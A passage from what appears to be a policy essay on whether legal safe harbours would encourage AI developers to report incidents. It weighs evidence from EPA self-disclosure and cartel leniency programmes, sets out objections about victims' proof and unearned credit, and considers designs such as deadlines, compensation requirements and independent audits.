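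*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), a study of US environmental rules, comes closer to isolating the effect of a shield. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. The study found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for them, and also if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. This matches the model, in which a shield and a greater risk of discovery both favour reporting. The study was observational, so places that granted immunity may have differed in other ways.

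More reports don't necessarily mean more useful ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. Many of the disclosed violations were failures to file paperwork. An AI safe harbour could likewise attract many reports of harmless test failures and few of agents breaking into other people's systems.

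Legal protection can also fail to keep people reporting. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 that the number of threat indicators companies and agencies shared through the government's automated system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the 2015 law's protections had not changed. A major contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns. Similarly, few companies joined the confidential railroad reporting scheme. Wei and Heim add that fear of exposure persists even in anonymous systems, where only the reporters know who they are.

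None of this research concerns AI developers, and much of it concerns individuals, who fear losing a licence or a job. A company with billions of dollars at stake may respond more to the size of possible damages. The evidence supports trying a shield, but it gives little basis for predicting how many more incidents developers would report.

### The case against safe harbours

GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours is sensible, given the evidence, but it faces two main objections.

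#### Victims could lose their proof

A candid report helps victims build a case, just as Hoefer says it helps prosecutors. Without the report, an injured person might spend years trying to reconstruct events from logs, or might not have the money to try.

A privilege that covered only reports made to a regulator would do less damage than these cases suggest. It would not have hidden the asbestos executive's letter, the tobacco lawyer's memo or DuPont's data on a worker's pregnancy, because none of them was created as an incident report. But so narrow a privilege would also appeal less to companies. If plaintiffs can still get the logs, emails and test results, it removes little of the extra liability that comes from reporting, and a company that wanted to conceal an incident may still choose to.

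A later victim may need the information in a near-miss report. These reports seem the easiest to protect because nobody has been hurt, and Wei and Heim report a consensus in the research that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. But the patient who received the overdose would want to use the first hospital's near-miss report to show that the developer had notice of the problem. If the report is privileged, the patient should still be able to ask the developer's staff when they learned about the altered dose.

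#### Companies could get credit for the inevitable

Some incidents would become public whatever the company did. If the chance of discovery in the invented example were 90%, the expected penalty for concealment would be $18 million and the extra liability from reporting only $1 million, so the company would report even without a shield. A safe harbour would then only reduce what the company pays for the incident, possibly at the victims' expense.

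In the Hugging Face breach, for example, a generous safe harbour might have rewarded OpenAI for admitting a role that law enforcement could have discovered anyway, since Hugging Face had already contacted them. The Medicare breach is a better case for leniency, because OpenAI found it in old records and Services Australia apparently did not know about it. But a safe harbour with a strict deadline would have excluded OpenAI's report, because the company waited weeks to send it.

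A safe harbour that also reduces compensation weakens the incentive to prevent harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other safety rules.

### Designs that answer part of the objections

The EPA's policy sets conditions to address violations that would have been discovered anyway. A company must generally disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before the government or a private plaintiff would probably have found it. It must correct the violation, usually within 60 days, and prevent a repeat. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, and the agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules. For AI, the hardest condition to apply would be that the company disclose an incident before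 others would probably have found it. Officials could instead use a simple cut-off, such as the day a victim or researcher contacts the company.

US competition law offers a way to encourage disclosure while still compensating victims. Since 1993, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins can count on avoiding prosecution. The Justice Department says applications for leniency rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Victims could still sue for triple damages, so in 2004 Congress limited what a company granted leniency owes to the actual damages from its own sales, provided it gives the victims satisfactory cooperation. The same law raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million, which made staying silent riskier.

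An AI version could waive regulatory fines and punitive damages for a developer that reported promptly, while still requiring it to compensate victims in full. In exchange, the developer would have to tell the people affected and give them the logs they needed to make a claim. This would answer much of the objection about proof, but it would do little to reassure a developer that feared the compensation itself, for example after an incident with thousands of victims.

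Any protection should end if the report is knowingly false or leaves out something important. Otherwise a company could file a report like Cruise's, which omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and still claim protection.

Developers can be given an incentive to report without reducing their liability. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbours for schemes set up by law, but for voluntary schemes it suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. A developer that withheld information would then lose money even if no victim sued, though someone would still have to discover the withholding.

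A pilot would need the same independent check, because reports could rise if companies disclosed a larger share of their incidents or if they had more of them. Suppose auditors searched a random sample of a developer's logs before the pilot and found 20 near misses, of which the company had reported five. If it had reported 15 of 20 in a similar sample a year later, the share reported would have risen from 25% to 75%, which would be much better evidence of greater openness than a higher total. The audits would also make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, which could itself encourage reporting. To separate this effect from the shield's, officials would have to start the audits well before the protection began.
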